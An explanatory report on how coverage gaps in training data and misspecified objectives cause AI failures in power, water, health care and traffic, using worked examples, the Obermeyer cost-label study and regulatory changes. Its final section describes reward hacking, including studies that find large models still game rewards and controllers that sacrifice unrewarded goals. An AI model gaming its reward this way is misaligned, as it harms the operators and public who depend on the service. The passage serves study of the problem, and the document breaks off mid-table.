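# Incomplete training data and misspecified goals as causes of AI failure in critical services

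## Two ways an AI system in a critical service goes wrong

A critical service is one whose interruption endangers life, safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport, health care, communications or payments. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work in all of these services. AI systems forecast electricity demand and the weather, score patients for risk, drive taxis, and maintain the software behind banks and utilities. Two faults recur when such systems fail. Either the training data did not cover the conditions the system later met, or the objective its developers gave it was not what its operators wanted. Some failures involve both.

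The harm a failure does depends on the service. *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), contrasts a bank, where a failed model might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with a power or water utility, where a failed control system might cut off the supply. The comparison somewhat understates the harm a bank failure can do, since a payment system outage also disrupts wages and shops. But it explains why an error rate that is acceptable in one business may be intolerable in another.

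### How developers train and deploy a model

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on electricity transmission and distribution, starts from the US federal law definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Most such systems use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in a large body of recorded or simulated cases, called training data, and uses those patterns to predict new cases.

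The training data for a model that forecasts electricity demand might be ten years of hourly records, each giving the temperature, the weekday, the hour, and the demand that followed. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The formula predicts demand for each recorded hour, and a loss function scores the error, for instance by squaring the difference between predicted and actual demand. A training program makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average loss, and repeats this until the average stops falling. Developers usually hold back some of the records and check the model on those. Deployment begins when the model runs on live cases and its outputs have consequences, such as changing how many power stations a utility keeps ready for the evening.

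Systems that take actions often learn instead by maximizing a number called a reward. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as commands on live systems, also receives a written instruction. "Objective" here covers the loss function, the reward and the instruction.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical objective, and that people's aims rarely come in that form. Developers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what operators care about.

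### A pumping station that learned from dry years

Suppose that a low-lying town drains its streets into a basin, from which pumps lift the water over a dike into a river. Each morning a controller reads the rain forecast and chooses whether to hold the basin at 1 metre or 3 metres. The pumps discharge at a height of 13 metres, so they lift the water 12 metres from the lower level, which costs €120 a day in electricity, or 10 metres from the higher level, which costs €100. On most days either level is safe, but in a severe storm water arrives faster than the pumps can remove it, and the basin rises by 2 metres. The streets flood at 4 metres, so a basin held at 1 metre peaks safely at 3 metres, while one held at 3 metres peaks at 5 and causes a flood that costs the town €50,000.

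The developers have weather records from ten dry years with no severe storms. They simulate the basin on every recorded day, score both water levels, and train the controller to make the electricity bill as small as possible. The controller learns to hold the water at 3 metres every day. Its average cost in training is €100 a day, the lowest any controller could achieve, and a check on held-back days from the same ten years gives the same figure. Then wetter years come, with a severe storm on one day in a hundred. The town now pays an average of €600 a day, made up of €100 for electricity and €500 for floods (one hundredth of €50,000).

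### The two faults in symbols

P_train is the distribution of cases in the training data, covering which conditions occur, how often, and what follows from them. P_deploy is the corresponding distribution in service. L is the loss, here the electricity bill, and C is the cost that the operators bear, including flood damage. Training searches for the parameters that minimise the average of L over P_train, but the operators bear the average of C over P_deploy. Only the developers' choice of data and objective connects the two averages.

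If L and C are in the same units, and E stands for an average, a simple identity shows where the operators' cost comes from:

E_deploy(C) = E_train(L) + (E_deploy(L) − E_train(L)) + E_deploy(C − L)

The term E_train(L) is the loss that remains after training. It is large when the model is too simple or training stops too soon, and ordinary tests detect it. The difference in brackets is the change in loss from the training data to live cases. The last term is the consequences the operators bear that the loss function leaves out.

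Any difference between P_train and P_deploy is called distribution shift. It can be a change in the mix of cases or in how outcomes depend on inputs. For example, if the town paved over its fields, the same rain would fill the basin faster, and even old records of wet years would be misleading. Distribution shift is not always harmful. If the wetter years brought only more drizzle, 3 metres would still be the right level. The fault in the original example is a more specific problem called a coverage gap, which is a condition, or a combination of conditions, that occurs in deployment but is absent or rare in the training data.

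L may also differ from C harmlessly. A loss that ignored the wages of the station's staff would favour the same water levels, because wages do not depend on the level. An objective is misspecified when its best achievable result differs from what the operators want, as when it counts electricity but ignores floods.

### Why more data or a better objective may not help

A thousand more dry years of data would not change the controller. As the number of recorded days grows, the average loss over the records approaches the average over P_train, but P_train contains no severe storms, and the loss does not include the cost of floods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field, says that a wrong objective can lead to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A low training loss does not limit the harm either. According to *Take Goodhart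 Seriously*, the gap between a proxy and the developers' intended goal can, in general, be arbitrarily large even when the parameters are near-optimal for the proxy. If a flood at the pumping station cost €5 million instead of €50,000, the training loss would still be €100.

Suppose next that the developers correct the objective and keep the dry-year data. The loss now includes flood damage, but that damage is zero on every training day, so the loss still equals the electricity bill and 3 metres is still the best level. The controller's response to its first forecast of a severe storm depends on how the formula it learned extends beyond the data. Since 3 metres was best for every forecast in the records, the controller will most likely hold the water at 3 metres again.

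Or suppose that they add records from wet years and keep the old objective. The simulation now shows flooded streets, but the floods add nothing to the loss, and 3 metres saves €20 on stormy and dry days alike. The objective therefore still favours the wrong level, and this outcome does not depend on guesswork about unfamiliar forecasts, because the training data contain the storms.

Both repairs are needed to train a controller that lowers the water before a severe storm and otherwise keeps it at 3 metres. If the forecasts predict every storm, the average cost falls to €100.20.

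| Training data | Objective | Level when a severe storm is forecast | Average cost per day in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry years | Electricity only | 3 m | €600 |
| Dry years | Electricity and flood damage | 3 m, most likely | €600 |
| Dry and wet years | Electricity only | 3 m | €600 |
| Dry and wet years | Electricity and flood damage | 1 m | €100.20 |

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, make nearly the same distinction for industrial systems in general. They separate "digitalization", which determines what the data capture about the physical world, from "goal encoding", which turns people's aims into something a machine can optimise, and they argue that working on only one is not enough when both are misaligned. Their "digitalization" covers more than coverage gaps, because it includes quantities that nobody measured at all. For example,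 a town with no gauge on the stream that feeds its basin has this problem no matter how many wet years it records.

When both faults are present, there is no unique way to divide the extra cost between them. The original controller costs the town €500 a day more than expected from its training. Under the identity above, all of it comes from the objective, because the electricity bill is €100 in dry and wet years alike and the whole €500 is therefore in E_deploy(C − L). But it is equally valid to change the cost first and the weather second. C equals L throughout the dry years, so correcting the cost adds nothing, and the whole €500 comes from the change in weather. Both calculations are correct, which is one reason investigators can mistake one fault for the other.

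### How official lists of risks fit

In April 2024 the US Department of Energy published an assessment of the potential benefits and risks of AI for critical energy infrastructure. It divides unintentional failures into bias, extrapolation and misalignment.

A gap in training data leads to extrapolation, the use of a model beyond the conditions that data covers. For example, a power grid's demand forecaster may have records only down to −10°C. If the temperature falls to −20°C, backup electric heaters switch on across the region, and demand climbs far more steeply than the records imply. A misspecified objective leads to misalignment. A program that schedules power stations to minimise fuel cost, with no term for spare capacity, would leave the grid with nothing in reserve when a large plant trips.

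Incomplete data and misspecified goals can each cause bias, a systematic error in one direction. For example, a model that ranks power lines for repair using past fault reports might keep neglecting one district. The cause could be a gap in the data, if the district has few sensors and its faults were rarely recorded. It could also be a poor choice of proxy, if the developers trained the model to predict reports when the utility cares about faults. An operator who finds bias therefore still has to work out what to fix.

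*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a third case, between a wrong objective and a correct one with insufficient or poorly curated data, in which the designer knows the right objective but can evaluate it only rarely. An expert might be able to judge any single decision by a grid controller but have time to judge only fifty out of a million. The system then has to extrapolate what people want from those few judgments, so the missing data is about the objective itself. Gaps in the data can also lead a system to learn a wrong goal even when the objective is correct.

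Regulators' lists tend to be looser. In an order of 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission listed the weaknesses that concern it in utilities' AI systems. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reproduces the list: hallucinations (fluent but false output), algorithmic biases, transparency issues, data privacy concerns, misconfiguration errors, cybersecurity attacks and "functional brittleness". Brittleness is close to what a coverage gap produces. The list doesn't plainly include a wrong objective, though "misconfiguration errors" might cover it.

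### Attacks, bugs and broken equipment

The town's streets could also flood because an intruder sent the controller a false forecast, a programming error made it read 4 inches of rain as 4 millimetres, a pump burned out, or a level gauge stuck. In each of these cases, someone interferes or some part departs from its design. With a coverage gap or a misspecified objective, the streets can flood even though nobody interferes and the code, gauges and pumps all work as their makers intended, so patching the code or replacing a part will not help.

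Defences against attack should be tested separately. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes a platform where utilities and vendors can upload a model, subject it to simulated attacks, and measure how easily an adversary could manipulate it or extract private data. A good result would be little evidence of how the model performs in wet years or whether its loss function omits floods.

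Attacks and hardware failures can overlap with problems in the training data. An attacker who corrupts the training data changes P_train, and one who searches for strange inputs may be looking for gaps in its coverage. A stuck gauge is a hardware failure, but if gauges stick every winter, the training data should include stuck gauges. Blaming a trained model for a failure also requires evidence. Xiao and colleagues open with a 2025 blackout that affected more than 50 million people, as a sign of how fragile automated control can be under rare disturbances. The blackout is weak evidence about AI, because much grid automation involves no machine learning.

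### How far AI now runs critical services

In a 2024 assessment, the Department of Energy expected no autonomous control of critical energy systems in the near term, but Switzerland had an exception about a year later. The national grid company, Swissgrid, must balance generation and consumption, which it does by calling on control energy that power plants and other providers hold in reserve for a fee. According to Swissgrid (2020), automatic systems called up the primary and secondary reserves, and staff called up the tertiary reserve by hand. Between January and May 2025, the company brought into operation a fully automated "autopilot", developed from an AI tool that had previously only advised the control room (Swissgrid, 2026). It predicts how much control energy the grid will soon need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators regularly check the results. Swissgrid's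 *Optimizer Autopilot* project page adds that the manual reserve is used first so that the automatic one remains free for critical situations.

These accounts come from the company itself, are rather promotional, and concern one function on one grid. Still, the system acts on a national power grid without a person approving each step, so the 2024 expectation no longer holds as a general statement. Transport has gone further, with driverless taxis that carry passengers through city traffic.

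In American control rooms, AI's role looks more advisory. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western US, uses AI agents to review requests to take power plants and lines out of service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, introduced the work as a pilot that still had to meet its performance targets. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system is now in production, and that each night the agents analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, with human reviewers making the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at the company that built the system, so these figures come from an interested party. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the Genesis Mission, a Department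 of Energy programme, also funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

Other uses of AI in the power sector are more routine. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could later reconstruct what information an AI system used, what actions it took and why. According to Utility Dive, New York's utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and the state's power authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation.

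An advisory system can still do damage if staff follow its advice, but a person might notice an absurd forecast. If the system acts by itself, someone has to set its operating domain in advance, meaning the stated conditions in which it is approved to work. They also have to choose a fallback for when it stops deciding for itself, which could be a safe state, a simpler rule or a human decision. The pumping station could let its controller choose the level only when the forecast lies within the range of the training records, and hold the water at 1 metre on all other days. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence actions on the grid may need similar fallback and manual arrangements, while more automation is acceptable for a customer's energy report.

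The US leaves much of this to the utilities. In September 2025 Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expected rules to lag behind adoption. In September 2026 New York ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, which suggests that the state's regulator did not yet know everywhere these systems run.

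## Choosing what a forecasting or scoring system is trained to predict

A demand forecaster or a patient risk model produces a number that a scheduling program, a control room operator or a doctor then acts on. Its developers set its objective by choosing a label and a loss function. The label is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, such as tomorrow's peak demand or next year's medical bills. The loss function determines which single number the model produces when the outcome is uncertain.

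### What each loss function produces

Suppose tomorrow's peak demand is equally likely to be 90, 100 or 140 gigawatts (GW), and a model has learned these odds perfectly. If its developers trained it on squared error, it will forecast 110 GW, the mean. If they trained it on absolute error, it will forecast 100 GW, the median. The 10 GW difference, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, comes entirely from the loss function.

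If y is demand and q is the forecast, the average of the squared error (y − q)² is lowest when q equals mean demand, because that average changes at the rate 2(q − mean) as q rises. With absolute error, a small increase in q reduces the error whenever demand is higher than q and adds the same amount whenever demand is lower. The average is therefore lowest at the median, where demand is equally likely to be higher or lower. Quantile loss gives the two sides different weights. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the loss is τ(y − q) when demand exceeds the forecast and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it does not. Its average is lowest at the τ-quantile, the value that demand stays below with probability τ.

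Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, used a simulated asset price to show how misleading a score can be when it doesn't match the quantity being forecast. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows the process that generates the price and forecasts its true mean every day. A "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the statistician has a much lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The statistician does worse on absolute error because the median minimizes that error, and in this process the median is less than half the mean. A forecaster who knows the process and reports the median has an average absolute error of 0.86. The simulated price is far more skewed than demand on a national grid, so the effect on demand forecasts would be smaller.

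Gneiting recommends either announcing the loss function in advance or naming the statistic wanted and scoring forecasts with a loss function whose average is lowest at that statistic. The second option fails for the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, because no loss function for a single-number forecast has its lowest average at that value. An operator who wants to know the average shortfall on the worst 1% of days therefore cannot get it just by choosing the right loss function for such a forecast.

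Developers often use Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, to keep a few odd records from dominating training. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) derives the statistic that a model forecasts under each loss in a family of such losses, ranging from quantiles at one extreme to mean-like statistics at the other. In the example above, a Huber loss that turns linear at 20 GW gives a forecast of 105 GW, halfway between the median and the mean. In a critical service, the odd records may be storms and heatwaves, so developers need a reason to use a loss that gives those records less weight.

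### When under-forecasting costs more

A grid operator that forecasts too little demand may have to buy emergency power or cut customers off. If it forecasts too much, it pays for standby power stations it doesn't need. Each gigawatt of under-forecast costs c_u, and each gigawatt of over-forecast costs c_o. F(q) is the probability that demand is at or below the forecast q.

Raising the forecast slightly saves c_u per gigawatt if demand turns out higher, which has probability 1 − F(q). It costs c_o per gigawatt otherwise. The best forecast is where the two balance:

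c_u(1 − F(q)) = c_o F(q), so F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The operator should therefore forecast the quantile at level c_u/(c_u + c_o), and can get it by training on quantile loss with τ set to that level. If the two costs are equal, that quantile is the median.

Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 GW and a standard deviation of 4 GW, and that under-forecasting costs 9 units per gigawatt and over-forecasting costs 1. The best forecast is then the 90% quantile, which lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, at about 105.1 GW. The table compares this forecast with forecasting the mean. Shortfall and surplus are averages over all days, including days with none.

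| Forecast | Average shortfall | Average surplus | Expected cost | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 1.60 GW | 1.60 GW | 16.0 units | 3.2 GW |
| 105.1 GW | 0.19 GW | 5.32 GW | 7.0 units | 5.5 GW |

The expected cost falls by more than half, while the average error rises by more than two thirds. A manager who compared the two forecasts by their average error would choose the one with the higher expected cost.

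Operators rarely know the cost ratio exactly, but a rough estimate provides most of the benefit. If the true ratio were 19 to 1 and the operator used 9 to 1, the expected cost would be 8.9 units, compared with 8.3 with the true ratio and 31.9 if the system forecast the mean.

The right forecast is harder to estimate when the cost ratio is very high. At 999 to 1 the best level is 99.9%, and ten years of daily records contain only about four days above it, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Real costs are also not proportional to the error. Reserves may cover the first gigawatt of a shortfall cheaply, while the fifth may cause blackouts. The operator then has to balance the actual marginal costs, and the formula is only a first approximation.

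### The trouble with average percentage error

Grid operators typically judge their forecasts by mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the errors as a percentage of actual demand, according to S&P Global (2023). Several operators had under-forecast demand during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who had worked for the Texas and federal energy regulators, told S&P Global that the measure was "wholly inappropriate", because "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

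A small example supports Silverstein. One forecaster is wrong by 3% every day of the year. Another is wrong by 2% on 360 days and by 20% on the other five. The second has the lower average error (2.2% against 3%) but may leave the grid short of power on those five days. Squared error gives large misses more weight and puts the two almost level (3.0% and 3.1%, after taking the square root of the average), but like any single average, it can hide the danger. An operator would do better to look at the largest misses separately and to distinguish forecasts that were too low from those that were too high.

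Percentage error also favours low forecasts, because an under-forecast of a positive quantity can be wrong by at most 100%, while an over-forecast can be wrong by several hundred per cent. In its introduction to a journal feature on the subject, the International Institute of Forecasters traces this observation back forty years to the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong and notes the possible incentive to forecast low. Suppose a bus depot's chargers are equally likely to draw 1 or 4 megawatts. A forecast of 1 has an average percentage error of 37.5%, while a forecast of 2.5, the mean, has one of 94%. This hardly matters on a national grid, where demand varies far less in proportion. With the normal distribution above, the forecast with the lowest percentage error is only about 0.16 GW below the mean. Silverstein's objection is therefore more serious for large grids.

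### Biased forecasts and separate reserves

Some operators already forecast high on purpose. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs most of that state's grid, told S&P Global that its "conservative approach" usually puts the day-ahead forecast above actual demand. Travis Kavulla, an executive at the power producer NRG Energy, said grid operators typically overestimate demand to commit more power stations a day ahead. He called the practice "load bias" and said it may commit stations that aren't needed. NRG sells power into these markets, so it has an interest in how operators forecast demand.

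An operator can get the same protection from an unbiased forecast and a separate reserve. In the worked example, forecasting 105.1 GW has the same expected cost as forecasting 100 GW and holding 5.1 GW in reserve. The separate reserve is more practical because several departments use the same forecast, and the one that schedules repairs may face quite different costs from the one that commits power stations. Also, if the forecasting team adds a margin to the forecast and the control room unknowingly adds another, the operator pays for both.

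A deliberate bias also makes faults harder to detect. The usual check for bias is the mean error, which the textbook chapter *Error measures* calls the key metric. Suppose that new electric heating raises average demand by 5 GW and the model misses the change. An unbiased forecast will now have a mean error of −5 GW, which somebody should notice. A forecast designed to be 5.1 GW too high will have a mean error of only 0.1 GW, so it will look accurate even though its safety margin has almost disappeared.

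A separate reserve must still vary with the uncertainty, since a fixed 5 GW may be wasteful on a mild day and too little before a storm. Where possible, the forecaster should supply several quantiles so each user can choose the one that suits its costs. Gneiting also argues that forecasts should be probabilistic, though many users still need a single number.

### Training forecasts on the cost of decisions

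When a forecast feeds one particular decision, developers can train the model on how well that decision turns out instead of on a statistical loss, an approach called decision-focused learning. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026) tried it on an experimental microgrid in Milan, a small power network with solar panels, a battery, electric vehicle chargers and a limited connection to the main grid.

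Two neural networks forecast the next day's demand and solar output, and an optimisation program uses the forecasts to set the battery's charging schedule. The next day, once actual demand and solar output are known, a second program buys or sells grid power to balance the system. If the grid connection cannot carry enough power, the program cuts off some demand, at a high penalty. During training, the method calculates how a small change in each forecast would have changed the battery schedule and therefore the final bill, then adjusts the networks to lower the bill.

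Compared with forecasters trained for accuracy, this approach reduced operating cost by 3.78% under normal grid conditions and by 30.60% when the grid connection was tightly constrained. It also nearly eliminated customer power outages, although its forecasts had larger statistical errors. The difference in savings makes sense because a microgrid with ample grid access can correct most forecasting mistakes by buying power, while a constrained one has to rely on power already stored in its battery.

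The 30.60% saving may overstate what other operators would gain. The day-ahead program treats the forecasts as certain and sets aside no reserve, so a biased forecast is the only way to make it cautious. A scheduler with a sensible reserve might achieve part of the same saving. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which reserve requirements can be a separate input alongside demand, renewable output and prices. Developers could then, in principle, train the reserve requirements on cost and leave the demand forecast unbiased.

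There is less evidence for larger systems. Saleptsis and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberately biased demand forecasts lowered the cost of committing power stations across a whole system, but they note that the method scaled poorly and relied on a synthetic price model.

Training on cost also ties the forecast to one set of prices and equipment. If the tariff changes or the owner adds a second battery, the developers may need to retrain the model. The forecast is also unsuitable as an ordinary estimate of demand. The objective is still a proxy because it depends on a penalty that someone chose for cutting off customers. If that penalty is too low, the system will cut them off too readily.

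### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

If a system is trained to predict the wrong outcome, a better loss function will not fix the problem. The best-documented example comes from American hospitals, which use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

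Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Their sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict their total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

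The score predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe disease among Black patients with the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and jobs, and to distrust and bias between patients and doctors. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on equally sick Black patients, an accurate forecast of spending understated their needs.

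The data did not lack Black patients, and more records of the same kind would only have made the cost predictions more precise. A simple count would also have missed the problem, because Black patients made up 17.7% of those automatically identified but only 11.9% of the sample, and so might have appeared over-represented. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, the Black share of those identified rose to 46.5%.

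They then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table shows what each model captured in the patients it placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
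| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels were defensible and the models performed fairly similarly, yet the Black share nearly doubled from the first to the last. None of the models came close to the simulated 46.5%, which was based on patients' actual health, something a model has to predict.

Doctors made the final enrollment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias caused by the bad label. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

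The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and again found that, at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients, 48,772 more in total. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model and its inputs but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was an understandable choice, since saving money was one purpose of the programme and the rest of the industry used the same label. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records. The blood tests are important evidence because they do not depend on a diagnosis, although a patient still has to get tested.

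### What has changed since 2019

The first official response came in October 2019, when New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the product, to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". That was correct, and the study had found the same thing, but the reply did not address the study's criticism that cost was the wrong label.

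Other developers began to test for the problem. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and found no indication of bias. Although Milliman was testing its own product, the result is consistent with the label having caused the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a measure that developers could use to compare labels before deployment. Among high-risk patients, it showed a clear racial difference for total cost (0.47) but no statistically significant difference for chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it showed differences for every label, so it does not give a simple pass or fail.

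From January 2025, US federal rules required certified health record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered, including the tool's intended use, training data and validation. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. In October 2026, the federal office for health information technology (ONC) removed the disclosure requirement and one for risk management, effective 28 December. ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes the changes as a way to reduce burdens and support innovation.

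According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards. Critics answered that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee such tools. The critics' argument seems stronger, because a doctor seeing one patient cannot discover a biased label or, as with the Epic sepsis model, a high rate of missed cases. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts.

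Anti-discrimination law offers less protection than it did. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under its Title VI civil rights regulations (HHS, 2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change took effect immediately and without public comment. The algorithm in the study excluded race, so a complaint about it would probably have rested on its effects rather than intent.

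A separate 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It covers even paper flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. A court struck down parts of the rule that concern gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among those parts, and it confirms that the remaining provisions stand. The American College of Radiology found HHS's enforcement plans unclear as the May 2025 compliance deadline approached.

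### Questions to ask of a proposed label

A buyer or reviewer can put these questions to the developers of any forecasting or scoring system.

- What would the operators measure if they could measure anything, and how does the label differ from it? For a care programme, the ideal would be how much each patient stands to benefit. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but some may be too ill for extra appointments to help.
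- What has to happen before the label enters the records? A medical bill requires a patient who reached a doctor, and a fault report requires a customer who called. Electricity meters record the power people received, which is less than they wanted if the utility had cut some of them off. A model trained on such records could learn that extreme cold lowers demand.
- Did earlier decisions change the label? A transformer that crews inspect every month may rarely fail. A model trained on failures might then rate it as safe, and the utility might stop the inspections that kept it working. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the care programme on the health measures they used.
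- Do cases with the same score look the same on an independent measure? *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends auditing a proxy before deployment by asking what it measures and for whom, with insurance claims linked to clinical data. The second source of data is essential. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have approved cost as a label.
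- Who or what would the system select under another reasonable label? Developers can usually train a second model on the same inputs at little expense. They should compare the lists of patients, power lines or districts the models select, because the accuracy figures may be nearly identical.
- Which direction of error is worse, by roughly what ratio, and who pays for it? The developers should be able to say whether the output is a mean, a median or some other quantile, and the staff who act on it should know too. The party that pays for errors may not be the one that chose the objective. In a Medicare pilot that uses AI to review requests for treatment, Nonalgorithmic reports, vendors earn part of their fee from savings on denials.

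## Setting rewards and limits for systems that control equipment and traffic

A controller opens valves, switches power lines or steers cars, whereas a demand forecaster passes its prediction to someone else. Each action a controller takes changes the conditions it faces next. Developers train many controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. They write a reward instead of choosing a label for the program to predict, and they can also limit what the system may do.

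### How a controller learns from a reward

At each step the controller observes the state of its surroundings, such as the load on each power line, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. Training searches for the policy π with the highest average total reward:

J(π, R) = E(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

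One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward just received is r, the next state is s′, and α sets how far the estimate moves. A reward at the end of a task gradually raises the estimates for the actions that led to it.

An agent can behave badly because its reward is wrong or because it has explored too little. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 10 points and normally loses 10 points for falling into a pit. If a student changes the pit's value to +5, the agent enters the pit because it has explored too little, although the goal is still the better choice (about 6.4 points after discounting, against 4.0). If the student changes the value to +20,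 entering the pit is the best policy. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, so developers have to compare it with the best possible policy to know whether to train longer or fix the reward.

### Why optimisation makes a small error matter more

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, many of them examples of reward hacking, and argue that today's large models still do it.

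Suppose the reward for each of a thousand ordinary pump schedules is wrong by at most €10 a day, but the reward for one strange schedule is €500 too high. An engineer who picks the highest-scoring ordinary schedule loses at most €20 a day compared with the best of them. A program that searches every schedule will probably pick the strange one because its score is so inflated. A controller can also stay in a wrongly scored state for as long as the reward remains high, whereas a forecaster encounters odd cases only when they occur.

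*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses rewards that omit some of the things people value. In its model, the world has L attributes. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The reward includes only some of the attributes.

The original example is a content recommender, but the same formula could describe a cooling plant. Suppose its operators care equally about low energy use, steady temperatures, equipment life and spare capacity. The plant's value is the sum of its scores on these four goals, and limited resources keep the sum of the squared scores at or below 100. Each score starts at 4, for a total value of 16. The reward includes only the energy and temperature scores.

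At first the controller uses idle resources to raise the two scores in the reward to 5.8 each, and the total rises to 19.7. After that, it can increase the reward only by taking resources from equipment life and spare capacity. It ends with 7.1 on each of the two rewarded scores and 0 on the others. The total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, although the reward rose the whole time.

In this example no score can fall below zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where the omitted attributes can fall much further. It requires that, for every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. Then, however low u is, fully optimising any fixed reward that omits an attribute leaves people with value u or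 less, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The set is compact if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical conditions hold.

The theorem does not establish how soon the loss begins, and real equipment often has physical stops that the model lacks. But it suggests two remedies for operators. If the controller must hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitably written reward tracks true value exactly, though it is hard to hold constant attributes that nobody has listed. People can also revise the reward regularly, which helps if the controller changes the world slowly enough for them to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among several works that propose limiting optimisation itself.

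### Reward hacking in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulators, trained systems of varying capability on each reward, and scored the systems with a "true" reward not used in training.

| Simulator | What the system controls | Faulty rewards tested | Rewards that led to a drop in true reward |
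|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Acceleration of a few autonomous cars among human drivers | 4 | 3 |
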